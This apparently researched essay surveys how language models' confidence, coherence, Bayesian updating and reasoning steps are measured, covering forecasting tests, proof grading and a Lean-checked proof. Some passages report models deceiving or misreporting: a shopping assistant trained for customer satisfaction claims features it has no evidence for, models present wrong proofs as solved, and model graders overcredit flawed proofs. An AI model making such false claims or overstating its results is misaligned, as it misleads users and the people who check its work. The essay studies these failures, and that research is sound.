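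How an evaluator asks a model for its confidence can matter more than what the question is about. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to choose one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and to decide whether to answer or pass. A right answer added one point and a wrong one subtracted two, so answering improved the expected score only if the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet passed on 27% of those questions.

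On the 842 questions where they could compare every measure, Ghosh and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.171 for the labels and 0.147 for agreement among repeated answers. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, scored 0.152. These differences in accuracy are modest, but the probe's outputs had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' raw stated confidence.

The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer the same and changed only the preceding text. The average probability of the answer rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and data set, the change reversed whether the token probability or the stated probability was better calibrated.

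Some of the disagreement may arise because the measures track different things. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. Stated confidence is therefore a worse guide to the truth than token probabilities, but not clearly a worse measure of belief, because we also expect people's beliefs to guide what they do.

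Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this link with action as their test. They gave models cases about kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social-science experiments, and asked for 16 different judgments and decisions about each. From some of a model's responses to a case, they inferred a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. For the strongest models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single probability stated by the model achieved over 90% of that improvement over guessing. Stated probabilities did much worse for weak models, whose behavior was also harder to predict.

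These results are more consistent than they appear. The near-zero correlations come from models with at most seven billion parameters, and in more capable models a stated probability seems to summarize well whatever drives their choices. Smolin and Wilder claim only that treating the stated probability as a belief lets an observer predict what the model will do, not that it is a real belief.

### Whether training really aims at truth

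The step from human ratings to truth is the most doubtful part of Hofweber and colleagues' argument. Suppose most raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will reward "Sydney", and training will weaken whatever leads the model to answer "Canberra". The model's states would then have the function of matching the raters' opinions, which is the same as matching the truth only where the raters are right.

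Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that human perception raises a similar one, because it may show us only how things appear. But the world corrects perception in a way that it doesn't correct ratings. An animal that fails to see a cliff may fall off it, while a rater who rewards "Sydney" may never learn of the mistake.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". This is an exaggeration, since raters who can check an answer have a reason to mark down a false one. But rewarding a model for pleasing people can make it less truthful. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a small model acting as a shopping assistant before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer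 wanted, it claimed the product did 21% of the time before training and 85% afterward. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 12% to 68%. The model's token probabilities on separate multiple-choice questions about the products changed less, so it apparently still had the information but had stopped reporting it.

The argument therefore depends on what the training rewards. It is strongest where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, because a rater's mistaken opinion then can't affect the reward, and weakest where developers must rely on opinions alone. Oddly, this means a model could have beliefs about algebra but only something resembling beliefs about history.

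Even a model trained for truthfulness was first trained on text that contains contradictions. If it contradicts itself, it may be incoherent, or it may be accurately modeling that text. Hofweber and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell which. They propose training new models on text with a known amount of contradiction.

### Saying one thing and holding another

The share-of-assent formula covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they accept that it would fail for a model that can lie. Detecting lies requires other evidence of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures lying by comparing a model's statements with beliefs that the researchers elicit separately, and it checks that the model's answers to related questions agree. Larger models pass these checks more often. The method still uses some of a model's answers to judge others, so it would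 miss a model that gave consistent false answers throughout.

Reading the model's internal activity might avoid this problem, but the researcher has to know which part to read. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that a representation of belief should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. Coherence alone is not enough, because many internal structures would be roughly coherent.

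An internal measure of a model's beliefs may become unreliable over a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations in which an AI system discussed its own consciousness or described itself as a god. By the end, the pattern had reversed for questions on the conversation's topic, so that it marked false answers as true, but it stayed roughly the same for basic science. If these patterns are beliefs, the model seems to hold different ones in different conversations.

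### One believer or many

Ruth says there is a 10% chance of rain and Owen says 80%. This isn't incoherent, because they are two people who disagree. If a language model gives 10% in one session and 80% in another, it is incoherent only if both answers belong to the same believer.

Philosophers disagree about which entity would hold a language model's beliefs. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to an entity tied to a particular conversation, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, also favor an entity that lasts for roughly one conversation, because a model reuses internal results it computed earlier in that conversation. If a company switches models partway through, the new model has to compute its own results, so they think a new mind takes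 over. They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant, which might appear in many conversations or be replaced by another character within one. Jonathan Birch thinks the links between successive steps of computation are too weak to support any lasting believer.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's probabilities vary between sessions. They had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict those that followed another, but usually less well than responses that followed the same piece did.

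An evaluator could avoid the problem by asking every question in one conversation, but the model can then see its earlier answers and may simply make the later ones match.

### What an evaluator can leave open

An evaluator can score a model for reliability by reading its outputs as claims and calculating the share that are true. The outputs don't have to be beliefs, and the same method would work on a dictionary. The evaluator does have to choose which output to score. If users will see a stated percentage, the evaluator should check that percentage, whether or not it matches anything inside the model.

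Much the same is true of measuring coherence. We can calculate a bettor's sure profit from any set of probabilities, whoever or whatever produced them. If a model gives an 80% chance of rain in one session and a 30% chance of no rain in another, the two probabilities conflict just as Owen's do. A company that let the model set odds in both sessions would lose money to a bettor who used both, even if each session were a separate, perfectly coherent believer.

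The question of belief matters when the evaluator wants to criticize the model as irrational, because that criticism applies only if the model has beliefs and the conflicting ones belong to a single believer. Otherwise the two sessions are like Ruth and Owen, and we can conclude only that at least one of them is wrong.

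## Testing language models for coherence

A researcher can test a language model for coherence by asking it for the probabilities of several related claims and checking whether they fit together. Andrews and Sarkar used claims about stock returns because the logical relations between them are easy to specify. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. "Large" meant at least one standard deviation of the stock's recent returns. Combinations of these ranges give 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a large fall" or "any rise". The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, as different users would, and did this for 100 stock-date pairs.

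In one case a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall in a stock, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. At prices set by these probabilities, a bettor could buy a third of a ticket on the fall and a third on the rise, sell a third of a ticket on the combination, and make 0.011 per unit staked whatever the stock did.

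This guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. A profit of 0.10 means that we could make the whole set coherent by changing each probability by at most 10 percentage points, and that no smaller limit would be enough. Across the 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 (about a fifth of a percentage point) for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2. Answering "50%" to all 14 questions would give a profit of 0.25, which is not much worse than Mistral Small 3.2's average.

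Even the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, made errors that rounding can't explain. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, but the model's probabilities allowed a profit of at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases.

The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because even the most accurate model did little better than a forecaster who knows nothing about stocks. Such a forecaster, giving each of the four ranges a 25% chance, would score 0.214 on the 14 events whatever happened. The least accurate model did slightly worse than this. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore tell two models apart by their accuracy in only 32 of the 105 possible pairs, compared with 101 by their coherence. The rankings by accuracy and coherence still agreed closely.

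### What makes a model more or less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar then varied their questions to GPT-OSS-120B. The model's probabilities became more coherent when they told it how often the stock's recent returns had fallen in each range. The probabilities became much less coherent when they told the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment. Naming the company increased incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline about the company increased it a lot. Perhaps the model interprets the same headline differently when the question changes.

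Some irrelevant details also increased the bettor's profit about tenfold. The researchers added notes in which the user mentioned having had coffee, feeling optimistic about the stock, or having a phone battery at 70%. One of the most harmful notes included the words "my gut says the probability is around 70%". A hunch might be weak evidence about a single event, but this note accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. A model that moves toward 70% for both "the stock will rise" and "the stock will fall" will give probabilities that add up to more than 1.

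The model gave the same answer in all five attempts at 95% of the questions, so most of the incoherence was not random, and averaging its answers helped only modestly. Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence, and asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated it. The model can evidently produce coherent probabilities when it sees related questions together, but doing so is partly arithmetic and does not necessarily make the probabilities more accurate.

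The model's forecasts were less coherent when the events were more closely related logically. The researchers compared sets of eight questions about two stocks or two days. Some sets contained all the parts of a larger event, so the probabilities of the parts had to add up to the probability of that event. The profit on these sets was 0.001 to 0.002 higher than on sets of the same size without this constraint, a large difference given that the model's average in the basic test was 0.002. Its forecasts for days years in the future were also less coherent, with average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

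All these variations involved one model and one kind of forecast, so other models may react differently to headlines or irrelevant notes.

### Questions about world events

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen forecasters on questions about politics, business and other news. The forecasters used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers checked the forecasts against ten rules. One is that the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. Another is that the probability of two events both happening should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

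For each rule, they measured how much a bettor could make from a forecaster's violations and compared this with the forecaster's Brier score. Some questions came from prediction markets, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
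| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one event happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With so few forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that forecasters who obey the negation rule are less accurate. Obeying the rule about conditional probabilities was a good sign of accuracy on both sets of questions, perhaps because that rule is harder to satisfy without understanding how events are connected. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything obeys the negation rule but breaks the conditional one, because the probability of both events happening should then be half of 50%, or 25%.

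Violations were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the negation rule on more than half of the pairs at least as badly as a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening.

A more recent comparison, FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, covers nine agents. These newer models research each question in a frozen copy of the web before answering. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, reports that such agents rarely break the rules of probability outright. It looks for less obvious conflicts. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers break no rule of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is a 7/8 chance that it will invade Austria.

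FutureSearch has a language model review all of an agent's forecasts and change the ones that seem out of line. It then measures the agent's inconsistency by how far the probabilities moved. The average change was 0.96 percentage points per question for an agent built on Claude Opus 5 and 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5. These two were also the most and least accurate of the nine agents on 1,430 questions. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

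This measure covers much more than coherence. Probability theory doesn't imply that Austria is an unlikely target, so the review also depends on facts about geography and politics. An agent may need few corrections because its forecasts fit together, or because they match the reviewing model's beliefs. The review is also part of FutureSearch's forecasting system, so the company has an interest in showing that it works. The measure may still be a good way to choose between agents, but we can't use it to work out how much of their accuracy is due to coherence.

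### Updating on evidence

Conditionalization also requires a reasoner to change its credences correctly when it learns something. For two rival hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and some evidence $e$, Bayes's theorem implies

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid e)}{P(h_2\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid h_1)}{P(e\mid h_2)}\times\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

Suppose a model treats rain as twice as likely as dry weather, and a falling barometer as four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. After reading that the barometer has fallen, it should treat rain as eight times as likely as dry weather.

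Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this using the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. They measured how much each piece of evidence should have changed a model's odds, and how much it did. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two changes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{BCC}=\text{corr}\left(\log\frac{P(e\mid h_1)}{P(e\mid h_2)},\;\; \log\frac{P(h_1\mid e)}{P(h_2\mid e)}-\log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\right)$$

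Across 6,460 cases, the coefficient ranged from about 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, and the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

A model can have a high coefficient and still update by the wrong amount. If the model in the barometer example moved from 2-to-1 odds to 4-to-1 instead of 8-to-1, it would make half the required change on the logarithmic scale. A model that always made half the required change would have a perfect coefficient of 1. Every model that Imran and colleagues tested changed its odds too little. Even the best made only about half the required change on average, and it moved in the right direction about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models had no training beyond predicting text, so today's assistants may update differently.

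Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two assistants, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now out of date. They asked questions with and without various kinds of evidence and recorded how confident the model said it was. On science questions, GPT-4o gave these results:

| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True | 98.6% | 91.5% |
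| True, with some false statements added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer, reached by luck or bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |

True evidence made the model more confident and more accurate, as it should. Irrelevant evidence made it less confident, whereas a Bayesian would ignore it. The irrelevant passages came from other questions in the same collection. Passages from a different subject had less effect. In a separate test, evidence from a reputable source raised the models' confidence more than an anonymous post did, but sometimes led to fewer correct answers.

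These confidence figures are difficult to compare with Bayes's theorem because the model may change its answer after it sees the evidence. On mathematics problems, for example, false evidence raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93% while its share of correct answers fell from 8% to 2%. If the model took its new answer from the false solution, the two confidence figures are for different claims, and a Bayesian who trusted the solution might have responded the same way. A test of conditionalization has to follow the credence in one claim before and after the evidence.

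*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares models' probabilities with ones that a computer can calculate. It reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, though often not across separate conversations. But models that answered without first reasoning through the problem did not update accurately, even where a simple formula gave the right answer. So a model can have coherent credences at each moment and still respond badly to evidence.

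Another test relies on the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the barometer is equally likely to fall or stay steady. If she expects her credence in rain to be 80% if it falls and 20% if it stays steady, her credence now must be 50%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments with simple artificial data in which language models violated it, and proposes tracking how a model's probabilities change as the model reads its own earlier answers.

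Training can improve updating considerably. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) studies models that have to infer what a user wants from a series of choices. Without special training, models often default to simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. Suppose a traveler chooses an expensive nonstop flight three times in a row. If people who care most about time choose such a flight 80% of the time and people who care most about price choose it 20% of the time, a Bayesian who began with even odds would be about 98% sure that the traveler cares most about time.

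Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate the predictions of a program that makes this kind of calculation. The models became much better at the task, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. This is good evidence that models can learn to update well from examples, but weaker evidence for the value of coherence alone. The program uses a list of possible preferences and a prior over them as well as Bayes's theorem, so a model that imitates it learns from those assumptions too.

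### Whether coherence makes models accurate

More coherent models are usually more accurate, but making a model more coherent may not make it more accurate. More capable models may simply be better at both forecasting and keeping their answers consistent. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general capability explains part of the correlation they found between coherence and accuracy. Forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam were also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. These correlations are a little lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for coherence, but the differences mean little with about a dozen forecasters.

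Accuracy can also produce coherence. The true frequencies of a set of events are always coherent, so a forecaster whose probabilities are all within 2 percentage points of those frequencies can't lose more than 0.02 to a bettor per unit staked. But forecasts can be coherent and still badly wrong, as Ruth's were.

Incoherence adds to a model's error. For the least coherent of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, moving to the nearest coherent probabilities would have reduced the Brier score by at least 0.003, whatever happened to the stocks. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst scores. For the most coherent model, the guaranteed reduction is practically zero.

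To find out whether coherence causes accuracy, researchers have to change coherence and see whether accuracy changes. Paleka and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o-mini forecast the answers to several related questions, then adjusting the forecasts to fit a chosen consistency rule. The adjusted forecasts fit that rule better, but they did not reliably fit other rules better or become more accurate.

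This is compatible with the theorem that some coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one, because the theorem is about total error over all the claims. Owen gives an 80% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain. If he moved to the nearest coherent pair, 75% and 25%, his total error would fall. But his forecast of rain, which was exactly right, would get worse, so a resident who asked him only about rain would be slightly worse off.

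Dragonevskiy also had mixed results from adjusting a small model's answers without retraining it. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% when the adjustment made the model's credences in a statement and its negation agree, but fell from 50% to 47% when it made the credences in two wordings of the same statement agree.

FutureSearch had more success. Its repairs improved the average Brier score of each of the nine agents by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, although only four of the gains were statistically significant. The less consistent agents generally gained more. But the reviewing model also contributed its own knowledge. Feedback that Russia was unlikely to invade Austria, for example, might improve an agent's forecast even if the agent had made no other forecasts. FutureSearch could separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of resolving inconsistencies by having the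 same model review each forecast without seeing the others.

There is better evidence that learning to be accurate can make a model more coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 50,000 forecasting questions, mostly generated from news articles. The reward depended on whether the answers were correct and how well the stated probabilities matched the outcomes, not on coherence. The researchers then applied the checks from Paleka and colleagues to forecasts about events up to 2028. The model's consistency improved by 44% on the betting measure and by 19% on a statistical measure.

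This doesn't happen with every kind of training. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions, and its share of correct answers rose from 55% to 83%. But the model became less coherent about chains of comparisons, such as which of three mountains is highest, and the bettor's average profit on these rose from 0.004 to 0.020. The results may differ because Chandak and colleagues rewarded sensible probabilities for uncertain events, while Dragonevskiy's training pushed the model toward certainty about settled facts.

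These experiments suggest that coherence and accuracy correlate across models mostly because better models are good at both, and that repairing inconsistencies adds a little accuracy at best. A coherence score can still help someone choose between models when the outcomes are years away. It is less helpful for deciding whether to trust one particular answer, because the correlations compare whole models, and a model that is coherent on average may still be badly wrong about the question at hand.

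### Why the results for people can differ

Coherence and accuracy were practically uncorrelated among the economists who answered questions about the cancer test. The result could be different for language models for several reasons.

In the forecasting tests, a model's coherence and accuracy scores both depend on the same probabilities. If an irrelevant note leads a model to give a higher probability that a price will rise, both scores are likely to get worse. The economists' two scores came from separate questions, so a mistake that affected one score didn't directly affect the other.

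The models also varied much more in ability than the economists, who had similar training. Andrews and Sarkar compared small open models with some of the strongest commercial ones. Correlations tend to be weaker in groups whose members are alike. For example, height is a good predictor of who would do well at basketball in the general population, but a much weaker one among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

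Finally, each model gave at least 1,400 probabilities, while each economist answered only a handful of questions. Luck strongly affects a score based on a few answers and can hide a real connection. So the two results don't contradict each other. Testing people on hundreds of related forecasts, or testing a group of equally capable models, would make the comparison fairer.

### Training models to be coherent

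In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on text the models had generated themselves, and the models' credences gradually became more coherent. Andrews proposes penalizing a model by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. A computer would generate groups of events with known logical relations and ask the model for their probabilities. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers could find a violation of coherence.

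Andrews suggests describing each event in several ways and counting it as a violation when the model's answers disagree across descriptions. A second model could search for questions likely to expose inconsistencies. Questions that are compared with each other should give the model the same role, since there is no obvious reason why a model playing an optimist should agree with the same model playing a pessimist. Similar penalties could apply to inconsistent choices, such as dividing a budget between goods in ways that no consistent set of preferences could explain.

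Dragonevskiy's experiments give some idea of how well this would work. A small model trained only on some known facts was incoherent enough about statements and their negations to give the bettor a typical profit of 0.28. Adding a calibration term reduced the profit to about 0.12, and adding a betting penalty as well reduced it to 0.0015. The fully trained model answered 85% of factual questions correctly, compared with 83% for the model trained on facts alone. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the penalty did not clearly make the model better informed.

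In the stock test, a model could avoid the penalty altogether without learning anything, by giving each of the four ranges a 25% chance for every stock every day. Its Brier score would roughly match that of the least accurate model Andrews and Sarkar tested.

Rewarding accuracy can lead to empty answers too. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only for its Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. An answer given with 5% confidence gained only about 0.1 if it was right and lost 0.0025 if it was wrong, so the reward did little to encourage an attempt. Adding a full point for each correct answer reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. This fix depends on knowing the outcomes. A coherence penalty doesn't use them, so it can't distinguish a useful forecast from an equally coherent guess.

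Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to consider related events before answering a question about one of them. This fits their finding that GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it was given all 14 questions together. Such training might also improve accuracy if considering the alternatives helps the model retrieve relevant facts. They did not test this kind of training in their experiment.

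Andrews stresses that "coherence is not enough", even for a model that satisfies every axiom about beliefs and choices. Such a model acts as if it had definite probabilities and goals, but the probabilities could be wrong and the goals harmful. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models' preferences largely satisfied the rules of expected utility but sometimes reflected unappealing goals. Andrews therefore recommends combining the penalties with other training signals rather than using them as the sole objective.

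## Judging reasoning by its steps or by its answers

Most current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is coherent if each step follows from the steps before it, and reliable if reasoning of that kind usually ends in a true conclusion.

Suppose two residents of the town where it rains on 80% of days see a wet street and conclude that it has rained. Anna reasons that the street is wet and rain always makes it wet. Both premises are true, but her conclusion doesn't follow from them, because the city sometimes washes the street. Ben reasons that the street is wet and only rain makes it wet. His conclusion follows, but his second premise is false. Anna's argument is invalid but reaches the truth on a rainy day, while Ben's is valid but reaches a falsehood on a dry day when the city has washed the street.

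If the city washes the street on one dry day in four, the street is wet on 85 days out of 100, and it has rained on 80 of those. Anna and Ben draw the same conclusion on the same days, so they are both right on 94% of those days, and counting their right answers doesn't show any difference between them. In a desert town where it rains on 5% of days, they would both be right on only about 17% of wet days, although Ben's argument would still be valid.

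Someone who cares only about truth still has a reason to want valid steps. A valid step never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so in Goldman's terms its conditional reliability is 100%. A chain of a thousand valid steps has the same guarantee, but a long chain of merely reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Checking validity is therefore most useful for long arguments, provided the premises are true.

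### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model to reason. Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Under process supervision, a person or another model checks each step, and the reward depends on those checks. The names are confusing because process reliabilism, which counts true conclusions, is closer to outcome supervision. Process supervision also tests more than coherence. A grader who checks whether each step is correct would reject Ben's claim that only rain makes the street wet, even though his argument is valid.

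Early comparisons used mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that outcome supervision needed fewer labels than feedback on the steps to get right answers. Getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or something that imitated it.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained verifiers, which are models that estimate whether a proposed solution is correct. A verifier trained on final answers is rewarded for approving a flawed solution that reached the right answer by luck, while one trained on checks of each step is not. The step-trained verifiers did better at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues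 warned that their dataset may have made final-answer checking look worse than it usually is, because lucky answers were a particular problem there. But step checking also did better than a fairer form of outcome supervision, in which a larger verifier judged the solutions.

More recent theory is more favorable to outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, the extra data needed to learn only from outcomes grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps. It concludes that any advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. However, even with unlimited data, outcome supervision won't discourage a bad way of reasoning that always reaches the right answer on the training problems.

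### How often right answers come from bad arguments

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges with a background in mathematics olympiads grade 5,062 proofs by six models. For some problems that also had a final answer, the researchers compared grading the answer alone with grading the proof as well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found the right answer about equally often, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. An evaluator who looked only at answers would have missed this large difference.

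Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, did something similar with newer models and difficult physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 questions in numbered steps. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
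| Right | No error | 130 |
| Right | An error, but the argument for the answer survived | 22 |
| Right | No valid argument for the answer | 2 |
| Wrong | An error | 83 |

About 16% of the right answers came with a mistake, but most of these mistakes were harmless. Some were in an approach that the model later abandoned or corrected, some were in side remarks, and some were calculation errors too small to affect the result. One of the two lucky solutions was to a question about which property of a violin changes, and in which direction, when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The correct answer was that a resonance frequency goes down. The model answered "down" because it misread the question as being about an amplitude, which also goes down.

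So for these models, a right answer was good evidence of a sound argument. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions with exact answers that are hard to guess. Lucky guesses are more common on multiple-choice tests.

A single wrong step is weaker evidence of a wrong answer, especially in the long exploratory reasoning that some models produce before writing a solution. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps contributed to the final answer in the reasoning of two older models, QwQ and DeepSeek's R1, and found that more than 80% of the wrong steps did not. A grader who rejected every chain of reasoning with an error would reject many correct answers.

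It is also hard to agree on where an argument goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' verdicts with those of a debate between two language models. The verdicts matched on whether the answer was right in 96% of cases and on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79%. When both sides identified a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. But answer keys can also be wrong. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective.

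Developers would like models to do the grading because checking every step by hand is expensive. When judging proofs only as correct or incorrect, GPT-5 agreed with the human judges of the Open Proof Corpus 89% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with each other (90%). Models do worse when they award marks. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that human experts fail a university-level proof if a core premise is wrong, while model graders often identify the same fatal error and still give generous partial credit. In one case in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a grader with the official marking scheme gave a flawed proof 7 points in all 16 attempts, while the human mark was 2. The proof used the right theorem and followed the expected outline. Smaller models graded such proofs more accurately without the scheme, apparently because they had to read the argument more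 closely.

Access to the correct answer can also make a grader seem better at checking steps than it is. When Yeadon and colleagues gave it to eight model graders, the graders caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but no more of those that ended in a right one. They had mostly used the answer to check the conclusion, which they could do without reading the argument.

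The best systems now write correct proofs of research-level results. Thirty experts graded full solutions to ten problems in October 2026 for First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none.

Models have also become more honest about failure. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so the evaluator can reject it without finding the error. On the August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. On a separate set of questions with final answers, it presented all of its wrong answers as guesses. By contrast, models from 2025 admitted that they had not solved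 the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus*.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can apply the step test. An author using a proof assistant such as Lean writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results.

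On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, there was no paper to read, only source code for Lean. The code runs to 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks:

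1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

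The fourth check uses several programs because any one might have a bug, and Lean itself has had a soundness bug. Two of the other checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory is consistent.

Nobody has followed all 17 million lines, so our confidence in the result depends on how reliable the checkers are. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and would not claim to know that such a result is true without having studied the argument. This is too strict by the reliability standard, because people who check proofs make mistakes too. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus probably misjudged about 5% of its proofs. Reading a proof gives a mathematician an understanding that Lean's verdict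 can't, but it doesn't make the theorem more certain than several independent checkers do.

### What the checker leaves out

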